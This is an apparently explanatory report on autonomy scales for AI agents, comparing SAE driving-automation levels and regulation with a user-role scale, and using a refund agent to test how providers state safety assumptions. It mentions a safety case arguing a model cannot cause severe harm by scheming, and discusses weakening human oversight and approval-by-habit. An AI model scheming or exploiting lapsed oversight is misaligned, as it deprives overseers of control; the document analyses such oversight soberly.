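# Autonomy levels for AI agents as a way to state safety assumptions

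## What a provider and an integrator need from an autonomy level

Autonomy levels for AI agents are scales that grade how far an agent acts without a person's involvement. A provider, the company that supplies an agent, would like to state in one short sentence that "these safety claims hold up to level N." An integrator, the company that builds the agent into its own business, would like to find the level of its own set-up and know whether the claims apply. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides an often-borrowed scale based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Other scales imitate the SAE levels, which grade driving automation in cars.

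A provider cannot test an agent in every business that might buy it, so it tests under some conditions, limits its claims to those, and needs a way to mark that limit. The integrator needs a check it can carry out itself, and needs to know what it must keep in place for the claims to still apply.

### The parties and the claim

An AI agent is software that is built around one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment through tools, such as a database query or a payment call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and classifiers from the term because their models do not control the workflow. The provider is the organisation that supplies the model or agent and makes safety claims about it. The integrator is the organisation that builds the model or agent into its own product or workflow and sets its permissions.

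Real supply chains often include more parties than a provider and an integrator. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers and deployers, and one organisation may fill several of these roles. Two parties are enough to show the difficulty. The provider cannot settle the autonomy level alone, because the integrator controls much of what the provider's claim depends on. The guidance on human oversight in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work the same way, with developers building the means of oversight and deployers choosing which of them to use.

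A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Safety cases date from 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally adopted them, and AI developers have recently begun using them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an older engineering definition that ends with the words "for a given application in a given operating environment". This condition is a problem for AI agents because the provider writes the argument but the integrator supplies the operating environment.

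*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a purchase by a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wanted a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals of its own. RobotCorp's team tried to reuse the safety case and mostly failed. The case covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. Reviewers took its threshold for severe harm to be above $1 billion, while RobotCorp had set its limit at $10 million. The case also left some known objections to its argument unanswered.

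They recommend that AI developers do what suppliers of safety-critical parts already do. Under the standards IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems), ISO 26262 (cars) and EN 50129 (railway signalling), the supplier of a part states its conditions of use and the duties they place on the buyer. They say no frontier AI developer currently gives customers a safety case of this kind.

### Assumption and guarantee

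Engineers who assemble systems from separately made parts often write a contract between a part and its surroundings. It consists of an assumption about what the surroundings must supply and a guarantee of what the part will do if they do. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service sends the agent valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

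Suppose the service correctly sends a limit of $500 and the agent pays out $700. The agent has broken its guarantee. Now suppose the service sends $5,000 by mistake and the agent pays out the same $700. The agent kept to the limit it received, but the assumption that the service sends the correct limit failed, and once an assumption fails, the contract doesn't restrict what the agent does. The money is gone in both cases, but the agent needs fixing in the first and the service in the second. Xiao and colleagues write the assumption and the guarantee as formulas that a program can check against the agent's tool calls, and their monitor reports the two kinds of failure separately.

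"These safety claims hold up to level N" is a short contract of this sort. The assumption is that the deployment runs at level N or lower, and the guarantee is the list of safety claims. A deployment conforms if it meets the assumptions under which the provider made those claims, and the integrator can then use the provider's guarantee as a premise in its own safety case. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, links components in the same way, by making the guarantee of one an input to the assumption of the next.

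A full statement of the safety assumption would be long. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what the top claim of a safety case should identify, including the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, the structure of authority and the criteria for acceptable risk. The case should also state which changes require revalidation. In the RobotCorp exercise, the claim covered three months, and a move from Gemini 2.5 to a Gemini 2.6 would have suspended the agent's right to merge code until the team revalidated it. An autonomy level is useful to the extent that it can replace part of this list, most plausibly the part about authority but probably not the model version.

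### Autonomy, agency and capability

People use "autonomy" loosely for three properties of an agent that can vary separately.

Autonomy is how far developers design an agent to act without a user's involvement. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice. They give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application without supervision. This agent is highly autonomous even though it can do very little.

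Agency is what an agent can do, which depends on its tools. IMDA calls this "action-space". An agent that can only look up an order has less agency than one that can also send money, even if a person has to confirm every payment.

Capability is how well an agent performs. An agent with excellent benchmark scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that ExxonMobil uses with less autonomy than they are capable of handling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its owners rate its capability at level four of five but permit it only level three of five for autonomy, because a badly supervised repair can corrupt downstream data systems. The other helps engineers interpret oil-field reports. It can carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise.

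If N measures only autonomy, a provider making a safety claim has to specify the tools and the model separately, since two deployments at the same N can differ greatly in the damage they can do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the autonomy level one of three limits on an agent, along with the tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

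### The refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop, the integrator, buys an agent from a provider and uses it for customer service. The job is realistic, since OpenAI names refund approval as a workflow that suits agents because it involves judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The shop's agent has four functions.

The agent reads order records without being asked. It drafts customer emails that staff edit and send. During the day it issues 1,000 refunds a month, and an employee must approve any refund that a rule flags before it is issued. The agent also issues refunds at night, when a second AI model gives the approval instead.

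The wait for the employee is an approval point, a place in a workflow where the agent must stop until someone allows the next action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how developers create one by marking a tool as needing approval. The model can still generate a call to the tool, but the run then pauses until someone approves or rejects the call.

The four functions also differ in agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines five levels of agency based on what an agent can read and change, and the refund agent spans the top three.

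| Function | Who else is involved | Agency on the scale of Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | No one | Step 3: read-only access |
| Drafting emails | Staff, who edit every draft | Step 4: changes that are cheap to undo |
| Refunds by day | An employee, for flagged refunds | Step 5: committed changes, such as payments |
| Refunds at night | A second AI model | Step 5: committed changes, such as payments |

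### Five tests for a scale

The autonomy scale must meet five requirements for the provider to write "up to level N" and the shop to check it.

Providers and integrators need to know whether the scale grades a product, a mode or an action. The refund agent would get one level if the scale grades products, two if it grades the day and night modes separately, and up to four if it grades task-action pairs, meaning one kind of action within one task. Products commonly mix levels of autonomy. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company whose single ticketing agent handles 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and does not handle the remaining 10%. A single level for that product would hide the differences that a safety claim depends on. Providers and integrators also need to know which components the graded system includes.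 *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in that case was the language model alone or included its memory, tools and guardrails. In the shop, someone has to decide whether the second AI model is part of the system being assessed or oversees it from outside.

Two competent people must give the same deployment the same level, because the provider's test team and the shop's engineers may never meet, and the only information they share is the number. In the case of the night refunds, one assessor grades the agent as supervised because every payment that needs approval gets it. Another grades it as acting alone because no person is awake. Neither has been careless, but if N falls between their two answers, the provider has excluded the night refunds while the shop believes they are covered.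 The shop also has a commercial reason to prefer the reading that covers them. Zheng and colleagues make agreement between reviewers a design requirement for their scale, and leave the study of how such judgments vary to later work.

A claim made "up to" level N must also hold at every lower level. A provider that has tested at level N extends its claims to the lower levels without testing there, assuming that more human involvement can only make things safer. This assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, a deployment at a lower level may have stronger tools. Safin and Balta call one such configuration a "supertool": a person triggers every step, and the steps include updating official records and sending formal notices. Second, the person involved may make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent that only gives advice can still degrade the decisions of the people it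 advises, and Feng and colleagues allow that on very complex material a user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. If the shop's provider tested refunds with no staff present, it still doesn't know whether staff who edit the agent's emails will notice a promise the shop cannot keep.

The integrator must be able to determine the level from its settings, code or logs. Otherwise it has to take the provider's word for a condition that it is supposed to meet itself. The shop can read the rule that flags refunds and check who or what answers approval requests at two in the morning, but it can't look inside the model to see how the agent plans. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers are often hard to observe. It advises buyers to ask for logs of tool calls and, where such features are lacking, to narrow the agent's use or look for another product. Zheng and colleagues have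 another reason to base levels on observable behaviour and on who has the authority to decide: definitions tied to particular models or benchmarks soon go out of date.

Finally, the stated level must remain accurate while the agent is in use. Some changes to human oversight are deliberate. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, and guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes standing approvals, where a reviewer accepts a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it go through without review. The guidance calls these useful for routine work, but they mean that a person no longer judges each action. Oversight can also weaken without any change in the settings. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, because a low rate or a very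 short time can mean that reviewers are approving by habit.

A log of approvals does not by itself show that the approver checked each request. If the shop's employee approves every flagged refund within two seconds, the approval point is still in the code and the log is complete, but a guarantee that relied on the employee to catch bad refunds no longer has a sound basis. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) similarly notes that a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees.

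## What the SAE driving levels define, and how regulators use them

The SAE levels, the model for many AI agent scales, run from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines them in a standard called J3016, first issued in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. A revision began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN, but no new edition has replaced the 2021 text.

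SAE took most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, BASt, and added a level for full automation. The standard is voluntary and imposes no requirements on any car. SAE International warns against calling a system unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of SAE Level 4. A car that does meet the definition can still drive badly.

### The parts of a level

The scale divides the work of driving between a person and a machine. J3016 uses the term "dynamic driving task" for this work, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. The task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a robotaxi can perform the entire task even though its passenger decides where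 to go.

Monitoring and responding together make up "object and event detection and response", the hardest part to automate. A car may hold its lane and its distance from the car ahead for hours and still fail to detect a load that has fallen off a truck.

A system is rated above Level 0 only if it performs its part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking stays at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control does too, because it holds a speed without reacting to other cars.

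Fallback is the response when the system can't continue because something has failed or the car is leaving the conditions the system was designed for. A person can respond by taking over the driving or by stopping the car. A machine responds by reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may handle all the ordinary driving on a motorway trip but have no safe response to a broken radar sensor.

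For the refund agent, fallback in this sense would mean that a person or system brings a batch to a safe stop when the payment service returns errors halfway through. The agent's approval point is not a fallback, because the employee approves flagged refunds during normal operation.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system, which can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once for the system to work as designed. The first edition used the term "driving mode", which SAE International now advises against because it leaves out many of these conditions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the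 standard changed as its users learned.

### Who does what at each level

| SAE Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
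| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At SAE Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is a common example. At Level 2 the system handles both at once. At Levels 0, 1 and 2 the person remains the driver and has to supervise whatever the system does.

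SAE Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road. An SAE Level 2 system recognises only some objects and events, so the driver must notice the rest and may have to take over without warning. An SAE Level 3 system performs the entire driving task within its domain. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must respond when the system signals them to take over.

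Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the difference in a 2021 interview with SAE International, using the example of Super Cruise, a General Motors system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Super Cruise is SAE Level 2, although it looks like more than driver support, because it doesn't guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. The driver therefore has to keep watching, and a camera checks that they do.

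A fallback-ready user must also react to some failures that trigger no alert. Under J3016, this person should notice a burst tyre, which they can feel, but needn't notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. The standard gives no exact figure for how long an SAE Level 3 system must be able to keep driving after it asks for help, only "at least several seconds". Analysts at S&P Global Mobility report that much of the industry's frustration with the standard concerns this handover and the step from SAE Level 2 to 3, and that many companies now avoid SAE Level 3. Wendling answers that a system can't realistically hand over in an emergency, so it has to manage every urgent situation itself before passing control to the person. Germany has put this rule into law.

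SAE Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system can always perform the fallback itself. An SAE Level 3 system may be able to pull over where the road has a shoulder, but it is still SAE Level 3 if it needs a person when it breaks down on a bridge with no shoulder. An SAE Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition whenever its domain requires it, so the person inside is a passenger and may sleep. The system may prompt the passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if nobody responds, it stops safely by itself.

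The 2021 edition also had to classify vehicles with nobody at the wheel but someone in a remote operations centre. Wendling describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a remote employee steers it around with a joystick, the car is SAE Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is SAE Level 4, even though the movement looks the same from outside. The refund shop could face a similar distinction between an employee who takes over a stuck case and issues the refund, and one who only tells the agent which of two orders the customer means.

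SAE Level 5 differs from SAE Level 4 only in its domain. An SAE Level 5 system must work on any road in its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could handle. It may still pull over in a whiteout or a flood. J3016 allows an SAE Level 5 system to work only in the United States if the restriction comes from laws or business reasons rather than the limits of the technology.

### What receives a level, and who assigns it

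SAE International assigns levels to a driving system's individual functions, called features, rather than to whole cars. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at SAE Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has switched on. Each feature has exactly one level, and SAE doesn't allow fractions such as 2.5. Under this approach, the refund agent would have separate levels for at least its day and night modes, and the shop's customer service as a whole would have no level.

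The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. J3016 states that no set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. A test drive shows what the car did, but the level also depends on who is supposed to respond to failures that may not occur during the drive.

This rule has some odd results. A fallback-ready user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still SAE Level 3. A feature designed for SAE Level 5 stays SAE Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle. A prototype SAE Level 4 feature is still SAE Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel.

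Outsiders therefore need information from the manufacturer to classify a feature. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, by a research consortium of carmakers, set out a method for assigning SAE levels to features and noted that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of proper use. SAE International expects buyers to learn a feature's limits from sources such as the owner's manual. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) looked at manuals for SAE Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Audi, Acura, Cadillac, BMW and Nissan, and found that they used the systems' brand names and left out the levels.

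Assigning levels by design intent works for cars because one company designs the feature, sets its domain and defines what the user must do. For AI agents, the provider and the integrator each make some of these decisions. The provider of the refund agent may have intended a person to approve flagged refunds, while the shop intended a second AI model to approve them at night. A scale that copied the SAE rule would have to specify whose intent counts. It would also fail the requirement that integrators can work out the level from their own settings, code or logs, unless those records showed the intended roles.

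The phrase "up to level N" is also a problem because it implies a ranking, and J3016 describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names. SAE Level 4 is neither better nor more sophisticated than SAE Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at SAE Level 4 for decades, while an SAE Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs far more advanced technology.

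The numbers do follow an order in one respect. Each step up to SAE Level 4 moves more of the driving or the fallback from the person to the system, and SAE Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. "Up to SAE Level 3" therefore refers to a definite group of features. But SAE International does not claim that risk rises with the number, and a provider who wrote "our safety claims hold up to level N" would need separate evidence that it does.

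### A level without its domain

A system's role is independent of the conditions in which it performs that role. J3016 acknowledges this but combines the two in one set of levels "for simplicity". An accurate description of a feature at SAE Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and the conditions in which it operates. SAE International calls this pair a "usage specification", for example SAE Level 4 at low speeds in designated city centres.

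An SAE level alone does not specify which roads a car may use, as Waymo's driverless taxis show. Božović (2026) uses them as the standard example of SAE Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to be SAE Level 5*. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States. Its cars kept serving city streets, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

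The cars operated at SAE Level 4 both before the ban, on 10 November, and after it, on 12 November, even though passengers who needed the freeway could no longer use the service. The level didn't change because the system still did all the driving and all the fallback on city streets.

Strictly speaking, California's order withdrew a permission rather than changing the operational design domain, which the manufacturer sets. Waymo's own pause is a clearer example of a smaller domain, because under J3016 a manufacturer may set the domain for business reasons such as managing risk. The refund shop could similarly stop its agent from refunding orders above $200. The agent would handle the remaining refunds as before, and a scale that graded only the human role would show no difference.

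### Criticisms of the levels

Critics have objected to the scale's numbering, its combination of several properties in one number, the role it gives to people, and the manufacturer's power to choose the level.

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), whose criticism Kim and colleagues summarise, argue that the SAE scale presents automation as a linear progression in which machines take over human tasks and more automation is always better. Steckhan and colleagues (2022) object that the scale treats human control as all or nothing. Shared control, in which the driver and the system act on the steering wheel together, does not fit well into any of its levels.

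SAE responds to the first complaint by saying that the levels are not a ranking, but it says so on page 36 of a 41-page document, and people still read the numbers as a ranking. Suppliers including ZF and Mobileye advertise "L2+" systems, a name that suggests something close to SAE Level 3. When the interviewers raised the term, Wendling replied, "There are no in-betweens!" She is right about the definitions, but consecutive numbers are a poor choice for names that aren't meant to imply an order. Kim and colleagues recommend either dropping the numbers or making it much clearer that they are only labels.

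Kim and colleagues also argue that one number cannot properly express a system's capability, its domain and the person's responsibilities. They would describe the human role separately from the system and its domain. SAE International acknowledges that it combines role and domain for simplicity, and its usage specification, when used, separates them. Better names alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since Seppelt and colleagues (2019) looked for alternative terms and found no optimal ones for SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4.

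Even specialists can apply the definitions differently. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance, which they describe as keeping the car centred in its lane, as an example of SAE Level 1. J3016 calls that sustained Level 1 feature "lane centering" and excludes lane keeping assistance from the levels above 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. The disagreement is mostly about a name, but two assessors who worked from the name alone would assign different levels. A provider and an integrator who share only a level number could likewise interpret it differently.

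A more serious objection is that people are poor at the roles the scale gives them, supervising the system at SAE Level 2 and being ready to take over at SAE Level 3. Many don't know that an SAE Level 2 system needs supervision. Harms and colleagues (2021), whose survey Kim and colleagues cite, found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no SAE Level 3 car was on the European market. Others know but don't supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot, an SAE Level 2 system, used to check for the driver's hands by sensing force on the steering wheel. Wendling recounts that drivers could defeat the check by hanging a weight on the wheel, and that some left the driver's seat. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) extend the criticism to SAE Level 3, which they say doesn't adequately account for the driver's actual authority and involvement.

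SAE replies that the levels describe the role a person is expected to play, whether or not they play it. This keeps a feature's level from changing each time its driver looks at a phone. But it also means the level is no evidence that anyone is paying attention. A safety case that relies on the person needs other evidence, such as experiments on how well people supervise.

A feature's SAE level doesn't indicate whether engineers have added protection against an inattentive person. Super Cruise switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention. Some SAE Level 3 cars stop in their lane if the fallback-ready user ignores a request to take over. J3016 treats this emergency stop as optional and doesn't use it to determine the level, so a car can have SAE Level 3 features with or without it.

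### Tesla and the choice of a level

Because the level depends on design intent, a manufacturer may be able to avoid obligations by declaring a lower one. Under the United States government's 2016 policy on automated vehicles, manufacturers were to determine their own SAE level, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, would review the choice and tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

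A dispute in California showed how much can depend on the declared level. The state required companies testing vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5 to hold permits and report crashes, but not companies with Level 2 systems. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla classified the city-street feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2. Using J3016's terms, it argued that the feature could not recognise or respond to some objects and events, so the driver was still responsible for that part of the task. Tesla expected the final release to be Level 2 as well. In July 2020, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had said that Tesla would complete the basic functions for Level 5 within the year.

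The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argued in a 2022 essay that Tesla was in effect testing a more highly automated system on public roads. Under J3016, a prototype keeps the level its maker is designing for, even when a driver has to supervise the tests. This rule supports that kind of argument, but it also supports Tesla's position if the company really intended to release an SAE Level 2 product. The department had first accepted Tesla's classification. In January 2022 it told the company that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

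More driving data could not have settled the dispute over Tesla's level under J3016, because the two sides disagreed about what Tesla intended to build. Wendling expects liability and competitors to keep manufacturers honest, but her example is a company that overstates its level by claiming SAE Level 3 for an SAE Level 2 system. Tesla's critics accused it of understating its level, which a company might do to avoid having to get permits and file reports.

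### What regulators attach duties to

Participants in an expert workshop held by Kim and colleagues said that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public, but turn to specific features and requirements when they write rules. Recent regulation fits that account. The UN rules and the British Act discussed below use a distinction much like the border between SAE Levels 2 and 3 to decide which systems they cover, then require evidence that assigning a level cannot provide.

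The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, which means SAE Level 3 or higher. They don't cover assisted driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes. Tesla and its critics argued about this same boundary between assisted and automated driving.

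For systems within their scope, the duties fall on the manufacturer and centre on a safety case. The proposal for the global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires the manufacturer to do four things:

- run a safety management system, meaning an organised process for finding and controlling risks
- test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
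- document a safety case that the system can safely perform the entire driving task
- monitor the vehicles and report on their safety after release

During the negotiations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, describes the rules as neutral about technology and use. So a robotaxi and a private car would come under the same framework. The domain still matters, because a safety case for city streets does not cover freeways, even if the system operates at SAE Level 4 on both.

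China released a mandatory national standard on safety requirements for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. A separate voluntary standard, GB/T 40429, defines six driving levels that closely resemble SAE's and treats Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The mandatory standard therefore appears to start at Level 3, about where the UN rules start. That scope alone doesn't show whether particular duties differ between Levels 3 and 4, or how far they depend on a safety case.

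The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the SAE levels and instead sets a two-part "self-driving test". First, the maker must intend a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously, which means that no person controls the vehicle or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. Second, the vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally. Unlike J3016, the test therefore requires more than a declaration of intent. The government assesses both parts for the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle will travel, so the domain is part of the test.

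The Act also assigns responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Some features require a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who must be able to take over when the system signals. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. For features that don't require a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

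## The five user roles, from operator to observer

Like SAE International, Feng and colleagues grade a system by the part a person plays in it. SAE's levels divide up a single task, driving, but Feng and colleagues' scale has to cover agents that write code, search the web or pay refunds. It therefore grades agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Autonomy increases from user-role Level 1, the operator, to user-role Level 5, the observer.

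The role names describe the user, not the agent. At Level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. The user-role scale has these two names in the opposite order, so "consultant level" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the scale.

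### Roles, controls and examples

| User-role Level | What the user does | What the agent does | Required controls | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | Plans the work and makes any choice that depends on preference | Helps with specific subtasks on request | Planning by the user; invocation or approval before actions | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2: collaborator | Plans, delegates and works alongside the agent; can edit its work or take over at any point | Plans, delegates and works on its own tasks | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
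| 3: consultant | Contributes expertise and preferences; asks for changes | Plans and carries out most tasks | Ways to collect rich feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4: approver | Resolves failures, supplies passwords and approves risky actions | Plans and carries out everything else | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can customise | SWE Agent, Manus, Devin |
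| 5: observer | Reads activity logs; can shut the agent off | Plans and carries out all tasks | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues chose the examples from public releases and demos as of June 2025, so some of these products may now belong at other levels. OpenAI's Operator is at user-role Level 2, despite its name. The two examples at user-role Level 5 are research systems: Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist automates machine-learning research. Feng and colleagues think the risks of user-role Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

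### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at each of the five levels. It runs on a frontier model that can operate a graphical interface, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the United States economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

At user-role Level 1, the user breaks the request into smaller tasks and does most of them. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and suggests code when the user starts to chart data. It carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them.

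At user-role Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In a research task, for example, the user delegates reading and summarising to the agent but handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in a search loop or invents references, the user can take over its work.

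At user-role Level 3, the agent plans the whole project and asks for comments. The user wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent removes the analysis from its plan. Later it asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent, request changes and have it repeat steps, but can't take control.

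At user-role Level 4, the user can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. When an analysis tool requires an API key (a code that gives access to a service), the agent asks the user for one. If the user has none, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before it writes the report, it proposes a casual, bulleted format and waits for confirmation.

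At user-role Level 5, the agent reads the literature, sets its own research questions, downloads government data, writes the analysis code and revises the report several times. The user can follow the logs or switch the agent off.

### Autonomy as a design choice

The model, the tools and the request are the same each time, while the user's job shrinks from planning the study to reading a log. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They add that even a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

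Feng and colleagues apply this argument to corporate safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which treated an agent's ability to complete certain long tasks alone as a sign of danger. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself at user-role Level 5, while another at Level 4 can't because it needs someone to approve a step. The second agent might count as safer under such a framework. But Feng and colleagues point out that if the approval takes only a single click, the two agents pose similar risks. Neighbouring levels therefore don't always differ much in danger.

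Some systems already let users set an agent's level of autonomy. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes EI2ROC, a prototype that assists dispatchers at a mine. Its operators can choose, for each agent and each class of situation, whether the agent suggests an action, acts after approval or acts automatically. In automatic mode the agent has more autonomy but less agency, because it may take only reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance.

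Safin and Balta argue that this link is general. An agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so it can work reliably only if its tools and data access stay within what the model can handle alone. This is another reason for a provider to specify an agent's tools along with its autonomy level. It doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, since a developer can still give any agent any level.

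Autonomy is also hard to separate from capability in testing. Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, which assigns a level according to the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a target score. A more capable model would need less help, so it could receive a higher level even if its approval steps stayed the same.

### Where one role ends and the next begins

A user-role Level 1 agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion, whereas a user-role Level 2 agent can also work on its own tasks while the user does something else. An integrator can check the logs for actions that did not directly follow a request or approval. Planning is harder to classify because a user-role Level 1 agent has to plan a little to complete even a small subtask. The user does the long-term planning at that level, but Feng and colleagues don't specify where long-term planning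 begins.

Between user-role Levels 2 and 3, the user loses the ability to take over directly and to edit the agent's work freely. The integrator can check whether the interface allows each of these. But Feng and colleagues write only that a user-role Level 3 agent "may" lack a takeover mechanism, so finding one doesn't rule out that level. For example, a coding agent might plan and write nearly all of a program in files that the user can open and change at any time. This combines the controls of user-role Level 2 with the division of labour of user-role Level 3. The assessor has to judge who leads the work, and the description of user-role Level 3, in which the agent does "most" tasks, gives no threshold.

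The shop's email drafts fit user-role Level 2 because staff edit them directly. If staff could only send comments and wait for a new draft, they would be consultants, at user-role Level 3. The difference matters for safety because a person who can take over doesn't depend on the agent to understand and follow a correction.

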